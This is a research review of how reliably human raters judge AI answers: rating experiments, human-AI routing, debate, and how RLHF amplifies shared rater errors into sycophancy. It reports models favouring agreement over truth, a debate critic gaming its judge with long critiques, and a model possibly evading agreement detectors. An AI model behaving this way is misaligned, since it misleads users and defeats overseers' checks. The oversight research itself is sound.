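Researchers still use agreement to validate the known answers for new tests. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had three professional annotators label 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about Japanese misinformation. To check the labels, two more people judged 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels matched on 94%. The new annotators saw the passage that the original annotators had relied on, so this was a reasonable test of whether people read the same passage in the same way. It couldn't show whether the passage was out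 of date or contradicted by a better source.

Niwa and colleagues' rule for combining labels also favours the annotator who seems sure. If one annotator marks a claim as supported and the other two say there isn't enough information, the final label is "supported". This is sensible because the first annotator has to point to evidence, which the others may have missed. But if the first annotator has misread the source, the other two can't outvote them.

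### Rating answers outside one's field

Huang and colleagues matched their experts closely to the subject, and found in the pilot that even small mismatches made checking worse. A specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning was often slower and made more errors when checking a report about how models retrieve documents, and vice versa. They give no figures for this, but the finding suggests that "expert" is too broad a category for choosing raters.

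Commercial rating can involve much larger mismatches between raters' expertise and the answers they rate. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported on internal guidelines for GlobalLogic contractors who rate answers from Gemini, Google's AI model. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, raters could previously skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". The new guidelines removed that option. Raters were instead supposed to rate the parts they understood and note their lack of expertise, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*.

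In a reply that appeared in Android Authority, a Google spokesperson said that raters also give feedback on style and format. The spokesperson said their ratings don't directly affect Google's algorithms but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work.

This is a fair answer to part of the criticism. A rater doesn't need a medical degree to notice that an answer about a drug is badly organised, and combining many ratings removes independent errors, though not shared ones. But ratings used only for measurement can still do harm, because a company that trusts a misleading measurement may release the less accurate of two models. The note about missing expertise could be valuable if Google uses it to discount the rating or send the answer to a specialist, since the rating alone wouldn't show the rater's doubt.

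*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reposts a Guardian report in which a GlobalLogic rater describes highly educated colleagues who are paid less than they are worth. Wages started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for "super raters", compared with about $30 for the PhD students who checked deep research reports. Rating errors may come less from a shortage of knowledgeable people than from how prompts are assigned to them.

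No public study seems to have measured how the change affected the accuracy of Gemini's raters. Peer review gives a rough idea of how accurate people are when they can choose what to comment on. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,267 review comments on 217 scientific papers, with expert judgments of whether each comment misstated the paper. Only 4.8% of the comments on language-processing papers and 2.5% of those on natural-science papers contained a factual error.

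AI systems had written some of those comments, and many comments are opinions, which are hard to get factually wrong. But a reviewer can stay silent about a passage they don't understand, while the students in the deep research experiment had to judge every claim. Letting raters skip claims probably prevents some errors in the same way, provided they recognize when they don't know enough to judge.

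The remaining false comments are the kind of correction a developer should worry about. One reviewer complained that a method had been tested only on Gopher, a model the public couldn't use, but the paper's appendix contained results from a public model. Such mistakes are also hard to catch automatically. Given the whole paper, GPT-5.5 rated a random false comment as more suspect than a random correct one only 63% to 68% of the time, depending on the field.

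### Which raters were sure

Most of these studies measured raters' errors but not their confidence. Hosking and colleagues asked whether an answer contained an error, but not how sure the rater was. Wei and colleagues re-examined crowd labels that recorded only a verdict. The datasets Zhou and colleagues searched and the choices Sharma and colleagues collected record which answer people preferred. Jafari and colleagues discussed uncertainty with the psychiatrists in interviews, but had no known correct answers to compare the ratings with, so they couldn't call any rating a confident error. Some raters who missed errors in these studies may have been guessing.

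Huang and colleagues asked students in the solo round to mark whether they were certain, confident or uncertain about their verdicts, and report that their confidence was high. They don't report accuracy at each level, so the rate of confident error is unknown, but it is very unlikely to have been low. The students got 39% of the hidden claims wrong. If they had been certain or confident about 80% of those claims, uncertain verdicts could account for at most 20 percentage points of the errors, so at least 19% of all their verdicts would have been both confident and wrong.

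ExpertQA comes closest to a direct measurement, because its annotators used a five-point scale from "definitely correct" to "definitely incorrect". Huang and colleagues drew 100 labels from each end of that scale. Specialists found the label wrong in 28 of 30 cases. If that rate holds for all 76 checkable disagreements, about 71 of the 200 "definite" labels, or 35%, were wrong.

The share in the whole dataset could be quite different, because an equal split between the two ends doesn't reflect how often annotators used each label. The estimate also leaves out any mistakes the annotators shared with the checker. The specialists could consult AI tools when they re-examined the labels, so they may have accepted some of the checker's mistakes as correct.

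## Experiments that give raters help

Auditing an AI checker's work made specialists much more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could also help lay raters, who make up much more of the workforce. They recruited people through Prolific to judge whether 1,918 sentences were accurate. Gemini, then called Bard, had written the sentences in reply to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking had labelled each sentence, and the team used their majority label as the correct answer.

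In the first wave, 475 people rated the sentences without AI help, though they could search the web. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Majority votes, with five or six ratings per sentence, were right 80.6% of the time according to the main text, though the appendix gives 84.7%. Ratings of "can't confidently assess" counted as wrong, so some of these errors came from raters who said they were unsure.

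The researchers also trained a Gemini 1.5 Pro model as an AI rater that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time.

### Routing by the AI's confidence

The AI rater was much less accurate on the sentences it was unsure about, so Jain and colleagues gave only those to people:

1. The AI checks the same sentence 50 times, and software discards any check with formatting errors. About 33 usable checks remain on average.
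2. The most common verdict becomes the AI's rating, and the share of checks that agree with it becomes the AI's confidence. If 20 of 33 checks say "accurate", the confidence is about 0.61.
3. If the confidence is above 0.62, the AI's rating stands.
4. If it is 0.62 or lower, people judge the sentence and their majority vote replaces the AI's rating.

The rule sent 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the majority vote of unaided raters on 71.3%, a difference of about 30 sentences. Using the raters' answers for these sentences raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

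The rule can't catch errors the AI makes confidently. The reported figures imply that about 125 of the 1,638 AI ratings it kept were wrong, and no person would have looked at them. Even if people had judged the remaining 280 sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have been about 93.5%.

### Ten ways of showing the AI's work

In the second wave, the researchers tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. People were already better than the AI on those sentences, so it wasn't obvious that the AI could help.

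There were ten groups of about 72 people each. One worked unaided, one saw the AI's search results, and one saw those results plus the quotations the AI had picked as evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence score. The last group saw two full fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't.

Only the group given search results and evidence did significantly better than the unaided group on the 280 sentences, with 73.3% of ratings correct compared with 67.3%. (A figure caption gives 69.3% for the unaided group, but the paper's more detailed results fit 67.3%.) The group that saw two opposing fact-checks scored lowest, at 64.9%, though the difference between it and the unaided group could be due to chance.

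The main problem with the other kinds of help was *over-reliance*, which means accepting an assistant's wrong judgment when the person would have done better alone. The table shows the share of correct ratings, split by whether the AI's verdict was right.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
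| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in that row. When the AI was right, raters who saw its full case did best, but when it was wrong, they did worse than chance. Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. One plausible reason is that a quotation can be accurate and useful even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it.

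Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict and a confidence score without the reasoning. With the verdict alone, the drop was close to statistically significant but not quite. Raters over-relied even though they had read several warnings that the AI could be wrong. In a separate test, an accuracy bonus equal to raters' hourly pay didn't reduce over-reliance.

The advantage of evidence over no help is less certain than it looks in the table. Its p-value was 0.023, which would be fairly convincing for a single comparison. But with nine kinds of help, the chance of at least one result that strong would be roughly one in five even if none of them made any difference.

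### What changed when raters had practised

The second wave had too few ratings per sentence for useful majority votes, so the researchers ran the evidence version again with 264 people. The majority was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy with routing to 91.3%.

Some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% could have come from practice rather than from the evidence. The researchers had opened this wave to everyone who had taken part before, and compared the results with unaided ratings from the first wave.

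A third wave suggests that much of it did. The researchers tested new groups, with and without help, from the same pool of raters, many of whom now had experience with this task or similar ones. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. With routing, overall accuracy was effectively the same whether the majority votes came from unaided raters (90.3%) or from raters with evidence (90.5%).

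Seeing all of the AI's output, including its verdict and confidence score, now made raters less accurate. They were right on 70.0% of the 280 difficult sentences, compared with 74.1% for unaided raters. Help that suits a new rater may therefore need to change or be removed as the rater improves. Routing still worked, because even unaided raters were more accurate than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about.

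Jain and colleagues also asked raters how confident they were in each answer, on a scale from "not at all" to "completely", but left these confidence ratings out of their analysis. The results therefore don't show whether help made confident errors more or less common.

### Research that made people surer of a wrong answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, measured how people's confidence changed. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. The freelancers first gave the probability that each answer was correct, then read GPT-4's answer and explanation. They knew the model was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, and half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer.

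The suggested questions didn't help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, and people who didn't were right 74% of the time. Both groups would have scored 75% by accepting every answer from GPT-4. The suggestions may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

After their research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second round of the experiment, where each correct answer earned a $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became surer of the whole answer when they confirmed any part of it. In one Lojban question, for example, both possible translations began with the same words. Confirming that GPT-4 had translated those words correctly could reassure people, but it gave them no evidence about which translation was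 right.

Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others did worse than nearly all of them. Ten people are too few to show that working alone is better, but the result suggests that the AI's answer pulled people towards its own level of accuracy.

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model did better than people alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the original benefit may have come from people answering for themselves when they knew the subject and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know.

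Recchia and colleagues also cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to do better than either partner when people were more accurate than the AI to begin with. Routing creates this situation by giving people only the sentences on which the AI is weak.

### Critiques written by an AI

An AI can also help by pointing out possible mistakes and leaving the verdict to the rater. OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), by training a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to write critiques of ChatGPT's code. Contractors added subtle bugs to the code and described each one, so that there were known answers. Other contractors then reviewed the code themselves, typically for about 50 minutes.

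CriticGPT caught many more of these planted bugs than the contractors did. On code with bugs that ChatGPT had made, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code. This kind of search could find confident errors before they go into training.

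CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. When contractors edited its critiques, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone but reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, so lay raters would probably find it harder to recognise an imaginary bug. Even scientists sometimes endorse a criticism they can't properly assess. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), experts judged AI-written reviews of scientific papers, and one marked a criticism as correct with the comment "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable."

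More recent AI reviewers can find a large share of planted errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all deletions of information. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which a lay rater would have to sort from the real errors.

### Debate before lay judges

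A single critique can mislead a rater who has no way to check it. In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them, in the hope that a false claim will be harder to defend than to expose. Results have been mixed and depend a lot on whether the debaters have useful information that the judge lacks.

In one of the first experiments, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people rather than AIs wrote arguments for a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories. Judges had 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. Quotations from the story made them more accurate, but adding the arguments didn't improve their accuracy further. Similarly, evidence worked better than opposing fact-checks in the Google DeepMind study. The team's follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate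 Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, which didn't help either.

Debate did better in two later studies in which the debaters could read the story and the judges couldn't. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that human judges did better with debate than with a single adviser when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used AI debaters, and non-expert human judges reached an accuracy of up to 88%. The same year, Kenton and colleagues had weaker AI models judge stronger ones. When nothing was hidden from the judges, debate did not consistently beat having them answer the question directly.

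Two more recent studies used lay judges and questions about the real world. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated claims about the disease, citing published sources, and judges could question the debaters. After the debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

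Rahman's judges were less likely to give up wrong answers they were confident about. Debate corrected about a third of the wrong answers they had initially held with at least 70% confidence. It corrected 62% of those held with less than 40% confidence, although the percentages imply only about 13 such cases. This is the reverse of the hypercorrection effect, perhaps because the judges had no trusted answer key and had to decide which AI to believe.

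Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific subjects. They deliberately recruited about half their judges from people who held a false belief about the subject. Accuracy went from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The increase with debate was statistically significant, but the debate percentages are consistent with a group of only 92 people, and 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing between two answers.

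When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' votes after debate, accuracy was 62.5%, or 65.3% when confident votes were given more weight. Letting the judges confer made no further difference. Confidence was a useful signal after debate, but a quarter of the judgments made with at least 85% confidence were still wrong.

These comparisons may make debate look better than it is in practice, because the single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A real assistant is usually right, so simply trusting it is harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues tested 192 people with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and showed some of them the AI's arguments for both answers before they talked to it. Those people were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance, but they did better than the others on the questions the AI got wrong.

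Some of the benefit of debate may come just from seeing both sides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an AI judge got 56.7% of hard questions right with one adviser, 62.0% with two advisers who didn't respond to each other, and 65.7% with debate. On easy questions, two separate advisers did as well as debate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), used a fairer comparison, though again with AI judges. One model answered a coding or logic problem and defended its own answer. In the debate version, a critic could agree or disagree. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge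 mostly treated its objections as testimony instead of checking them. Where debate helped, a single critique provided most of the benefit, so a developer may not need the later rounds.

Debaters can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), an AI critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques, until the researchers limited their length. Lay people might be vulnerable to the same tactic, since in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised people's confidence.

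### Choosing a threshold without known answers

Jain and colleagues chose the routing threshold of 0.62 because it gave some of the best results on the 1,918 sentences, and reported its accuracy on those same sentences. This probably makes the benefit look somewhat larger than it would be on new sentences. They acknowledge that they had no separate data for choosing the threshold. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the basic result doesn't depend on using exactly 0.62. But the later waves reused the same sentences, so they don't provide an independent test. Choosing the threshold on half of the sentences and scoring it on the other half would have given a more reliable estimate.

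A developer using the rule would also need known answers to find where people start to do better than the AI. The right threshold could change whenever the AI improves, the raters gain experience or the questions get harder. Without known answers, the developer might not notice that showing raters the AI's verdict had started to make their judgments worse.

All of these experiments used questions that researchers could already answer, such as what happened in a story or where someone had planted a bug. Developers most need help with questions that nobody has answered reliably, but with those questions it is much harder to tell whether help has corrected a rater or only persuaded them. Jain and colleagues expect such tests to become harder to run as AI improves, because even experts will struggle to provide the correct answers.

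## How training turns raters' errors into model behaviour

Developers collect many labels partly in the hope that raters' mistakes will cancel out. If five raters err independently and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

When each rater is right 75% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. When each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy.

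Voting improved accuracy much less among real raters than it would among independent ones. In the Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues, unaided raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority was right on only 80.6% of sentences, with an average of 5.5 ratings each. The gap appeared again in the study's third wave, when individuals were right 82.7% of the time. A majority of three independent raters with that accuracy would be right 92% of the time. The actual majority, with an average of 3.6 ratings per sentence, was right 85.8% of the time.

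### Why voting helped less than the formula predicts

The formula assumes that every sentence is equally hard. Suppose instead that raters are each right 90% of the time on seven sentences in ten, and 40% of the time on the other three, perhaps because a popular website has those facts wrong. Their average accuracy is still 75%. A majority of five is right on 99% of the easy sentences and 32% of the misleading ones, or 79% overall, which is close to what the real raters managed.

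More raters would not help in this example. A majority vote of eleven raters is right on 77% of the sentences, and accuracy falls towards 70% as more raters are added, because the majority ends up right on every easy sentence and wrong on every misleading one. *Odds Law* (2026) shows more generally that when raters share influences such as training or blind spots, the error rate of a very large majority settles at the share of cases in which those influences make the average rater more likely to be wrong than right.

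Raters don't have to talk to each other for this to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that secret votes are statistically independent. Two strangers who search for the same phrase and land on the same page will tend to be right or wrong together. According to the entry, larger groups still do better if raters' chance of being right is above 50% by any given margin at least as often as it is below 50% by that margin. The example breaks this condition, since raters' chance of being right is 40% on three sentences in ten and never 60%.

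Another measure of the loss is the effective number of raters, meaning how many independent raters would give an equally steady vote. If γ is the correlation between two raters' errors, *Odds Law* puts this number at n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) for a group of n raters. In the example γ is 0.28, so five raters are equivalent to about 2.4 independent ones, and a group of any size is equivalent to at most 3.6. A higher number means a steadier vote, but a steady vote can still be wrong. AI raters have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of AI judges was equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.4 independent votes, and that the best single judge beat the panel.

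The scoring rules in the Google DeepMind study probably explain part of the gap too. Jain and colleagues counted a tied vote as "Inaccurate", so every tie on an accurate sentence was an error. Six independent raters who are each right 75% of the time will tie 13% of the time, and under this rule their collective verdict would be right on only 83% of accurate sentences but 96% of inaccurate ones. The researchers also counted ratings from people who said they couldn't judge as errors. Some of the reference answers may have been wrong as well. If 3% were, a crowd that was really right 90% of the time would score about 88%.

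We can't tell how much each of these contributed. If the appendix's figure of 84.7% is correct, there is only about half as much to explain. But average individual accuracy alone doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote will be. When raters saw the AI's evidence for the 280 sentences it was least sure about, individuals were right 75.1% of the time, the same as in the first wave, and the majority was right 84.5% of the time.

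### From labels to rewards

In standard RLHF, the reward model learns from individual labels, which don't have to be combined by a vote on each question. What it learns depends on how the labels are split between the possible answers.

Most reward models use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952 and turns a comparison into a difference between two scores. If answer A has reward r(A) and answer B has reward r(B), then

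probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The reward gap r(A) − r(B) is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer A to B. If 50% of raters prefer A, the gap is zero. If 70% do, the odds are 7 to 3 and the gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.847. Only the gap matters, because adding the same number to both rewards leaves the odds unchanged.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores until its predicted percentages match the labels as closely as possible. With enough labels on one question and no other constraints, it will predict that 70% of raters prefer Philadelphia because 70% of them do. This is a good prediction of what raters want, but it becomes a problem when a developer treats it as a measure of which answer is better.

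Next, training adjusts the policy to earn more reward. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the *base policy*, the same model before this stage, because the reward model is only reliable on answers like those it has seen. The policy is therefore trying to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the base policy

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The *optimisation strength* β sets how hard training pushes: a larger β means a weaker penalty. The best possible policy under this rule has a simple form:

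new probability of an answer ∝ base probability × e^(β × reward)

When there are only two answers, the odds between them change by a factor of e^(β × reward gap).

Papers define β differently. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the weight of the penalty, so a β of 0.1 in that paper would be 10 here. The paper's method, DPO, trains the policy directly on preference labels without a separate reward model. It aims at the same best policy as training with one, so it does not remove raters' mistakes.

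### What happens to Harrisburg

Suppose the base policy names Harrisburg as the capital of Pennsylvania 90% of the time and Philadelphia 10% of the time. When raters compare the two answers, 70% prefer Philadelphia. The odds in favour of Harrisburg start at 9 to 1, and training multiplies them by 3/7 for each unit of β. At β = 1 the odds fall to 3.86 to 1, so the model answers correctly 79% of the time.

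The table shows how accuracy changes with β and with the share of raters who prefer the wrong answer.

| Raters who prefer Philadelphia | Reward gap in its favour | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.386 | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 55% | 0.201 | 88% | 86% | 77% | 55% |
| 70% | 0.847 | 79% | 62% | 11.5% | 0.2% |

The first row shows independent slips. If every rater knows the capital but one in five clicks the wrong button, a fifth of the labels are false. Training still makes the model more accurate, because most comparisons favour the correct answer. Up to a point, this is a reason not to worry much about careless raters.

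In the bottom row, the model gives the false answer almost every time, even though 30% of the labels are correct. Strong optimisation keeps pushing the model towards whichever answer has the higher reward instead of reproducing the raters' 70–30 split. At β = 2.6 the model names each city half the time, and beyond that it is wrong more often than right.

Rafailov and colleagues raise a similar worry about models trained to imitate text, which is that a model should know about a misconception that 50% of people believe but shouldn't repeat it in 50% of its answers. Preference training solves this problem only when raters are better informed than the people who wrote the text. If the raters are also evenly split, the true and false answers earn the same reward, and training doesn't change how often the model gives each. If slightly more than half of the raters hold the misconception, training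 makes the model repeat it more often.

Real labels will often contain both kinds of error. If 70% of raters believe the capital is Philadelphia and everyone also clicks the button they didn't intend 20% of the time, 62% of labels favour Philadelphia. The reward gap shrinks from 0.847 to 0.49 because mistaken raters sometimes choose the right answer by accident. When raters share a false belief, careful ones can therefore do more damage than careless ones.

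### When training amplifies an error

The Harrisburg case has only two possible answers, but a real model can phrase each of them in thousands of ways. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the general case. The paper is mainly about sycophancy, but its first results hold for any behaviour that a researcher can flag in an answer, including naming the wrong capital when the user has no opinion about it.

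They start from the best policy in the formula above and ask when a flagged behaviour becomes more common. The exact answer is

change in how often it happens = Cov(flag, e^(β × reward)) / Z

Here *flag* is 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when flagged answers tend to have higher values of e^(β × reward) than others. Z is the average of e^(β × reward). Cov and Z are both calculated over answers from the base policy. So training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the answers with the highest rewards.

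For a flag that is either on or off, the covariance is the product of three quantities: the share of base answers with the behaviour, the share without it, and the difference between the two groups' average values of e^(β × reward). In the Harrisburg case, with β = 1 and the reward for Harrisburg set to zero, this is 0.1 × 0.9 × (2.333 − 1), or 0.12. Dividing by Z (1.133) gives 0.106, so Philadelphia goes from 10% of answers to 20.6%, in line with the table.

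The first two parts explain why a confident base policy is hard to change. When the policy is right 99.9% of the time, the product of the two shares is about 0.001 instead of 0.09. With 70% of raters still mistaken, training at β = 1 then lowers its accuracy only to 99.8%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that near-certainty effectively eliminates the amplification.

This is true when optimisation is fairly weak, but less reassuring when β is large. This policy's accuracy is 93.5% at β = 5 and 17% at β = 10. A model that knows its subject has some protection against mistaken raters, but the protection weakens the harder the developer trains it. In this calculation, only a model that never gives the false answer is completely safe, because training has no false answers to amplify.

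### Average rewards and extreme ones

When β is small, the exact condition simplifies, and a behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it have a higher average reward than answers that don't. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the *mean reward gap*.

A developer who checks only average rewards can be badly misled about the effect of strong optimisation. The paper's appendix gives a counterexample in which the direction reverses as β grows. To adapt it to the Harrisburg case, suppose every Harrisburg answer has a reward of 1. Nine in ten Philadelphia answers are unconvincing and have a reward of 0. The rest are polished paragraphs about Independence Hall and the Continental Congress, which raters like so much that each has a reward of 5.

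The average reward is 1 for Harrisburg and 0.5 for Philadelphia, so the correct answer scores higher on average. Raters would also choose Harrisburg in about 66% of comparisons. At β = 0.1, training makes the model very slightly more accurate. At β = 1, accuracy falls from 90% to 61%, and at β = 2 it falls to 3%, because the model produces the polished paragraph much more often. The raters in this example are right about most of the false answers they see, but they make one serious mistake, which training amplifies.

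Shapira and colleagues then trace the mean reward gap back to the labels. They consider only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They calculate the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer in each pair, then average these values across pairs. If raters' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the mean reward gap.

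Because the average uses log odds, it can favour a different answer than a simple count of wins would. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so obviously false that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log odds are about −0.1, so agreement gets a slightly lower reward. A developer who counts how often raters prefer sycophantic answers could therefore be wrong about whether training will increase or reduce sycophancy.

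Raters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a reward model that gives each answer a single score can't reproduce those preferences. The paper gives an artificial case with four answers in which the labels lean towards agreement (0.316 on the log-odds scale), but the fitted rewards lean slightly the other way (−0.066). It also proves that a large enough lean in the labels can't be reversed in this way. If all the probabilities involved, real and predicted, are between 10% and 90%, the Harrisburg gap of 0.847 keeps its sign as long as the reward model's predictions on mixed pairs are off by less than about 7.6 percentage points on average.

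### Why raters might favour a false belief

A rater might prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken user for either of two reasons. The rater may know the answer is false but find it kinder or more supportive, or may share the user's mistaken belief, which Shapira and colleagues call *self-agreement*. The label is the same in both cases, so the reward model can't distinguish a polite rater from a confidently mistaken one.

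They conjecture that self-agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers. Someone who asks "Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, right?" is much more likely to hold that belief than a rater picked at random. If the conjecture is right, developers could reduce sycophancy by having someone other than the question's author judge the answers. The conjecture seems very plausible, but they haven't tested it, and a new rater would help less with a misconception that most people share.

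### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In *best-of-N sampling*, the base policy writes N answers and software returns the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues find much the same pattern here, with N in place of β. A larger N selects answers from higher on the reward scale, so behaviours that are common among high-reward answers become more common in the output.

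In the Harrisburg case, the software returns Philadelphia if any of the N answers is Philadelphia. Accuracy is therefore 0.9 to the power of N, which is 66% with 4 answers, 19% with 16 and about 0.1% with 64.

These figures don't depend on the size of the raters' majority. Best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards, so if the reward model has learned the labels accurately, best-of-N will lower accuracy as much when 51% of raters prefer Philadelphia as when 99% do. Likewise, if a narrow majority prefers Harrisburg, choosing the best of four answers raises accuracy to 99.99%. Training with a small β, by contrast, changes the model much less when the majority is narrow.

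### How often real reward models favour the false answer

Shapira and colleagues also measured reward gaps in three public reward models, which had roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and were trained on human comparisons. They used factual questions from a test set that Sharma and colleagues built to study sycophancy. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but adds that they're really not sure. In others, the user responds to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

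For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate and correct any mistake. The reward models scored all 128. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward. This share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size.

On the other 60% to 70% of prompts, the rewards favoured correcting the user. In this test, public reward models therefore scored agreement above truth on a large minority of questions, but not in general. Stronger optimisation would be expected to do harm on that minority.

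The researchers tested this prediction with best-of-N sampling from a different model. As N grew, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often on prompts where the rewards had favoured agreement, and less often where they had favoured correction. This is good evidence that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. It's weaker evidence about training in general, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the gap and pick the answers, so some of the match was bound to appear. They also found more sycophancy in a model after RLHF than before it, but they compared only one pair of models.

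The researchers acknowledge a significant weakness in the 30% to 40% figure. Instructions to support the user probably also made the answers warmer and more assertive, and the researchers didn't control for tone or length. Some of the gap could therefore be a preference for an encouraging style. A few questions, such as one about the model's favourite colour, also have no correct answer.

Nobody checked what the original raters believed, so the reward models could have favoured a false answer because raters thought it was true, because raters liked agreement, or because the models generalised badly from labels on other subjects. The experiment shows that such gaps exist in models trained on human labels, but not how many come from confident errors.

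### A penalty for agreeing

The paper also proposes a correction. When a prompt contains a false belief, the developer subtracts a fixed amount, λ, from the reward of every answer that agrees with that belief. The researchers calculate the smallest λ that stops training from making agreement more common than it was in the base policy. They prove that the resulting policy is the closest to ordinary RLHF of all the policies that meet this requirement, so it should preserve as much as possible of what else the model learned.

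The same idea applied to Harrisburg gives λ = 0.847. This cancels the raters' preference exactly, so accuracy stays at 90% for every β. The penalty stops the model from becoming less accurate, but can't make it more accurate than it was at the start.

The right λ can also depend on β. In the version with the polished paragraph, the penalty must be 1.76 at β = 1 but 2.85 at β = 2. A developer who calculated it for β = 1 but trained at β = 2 would get an accuracy of about 50%. Shapira and colleagues suggest using one λ for all prompts in practice, since calculating one for each prompt would take too much computation and might not work on new prompts. With a single λ, the guarantee applies only on average, so agreement could still increase on some questions.

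A bigger difficulty is that the developer must know which prompts contain false beliefs and have software that reliably detects agreement. A model under training may learn to agree in ways the software misses, for example by framing the facts selectively. Papadatos and Freedman reported in 2024 that subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their version, so it's unclear whether that version preserves more of RLHF's benefits than simpler penalties do.

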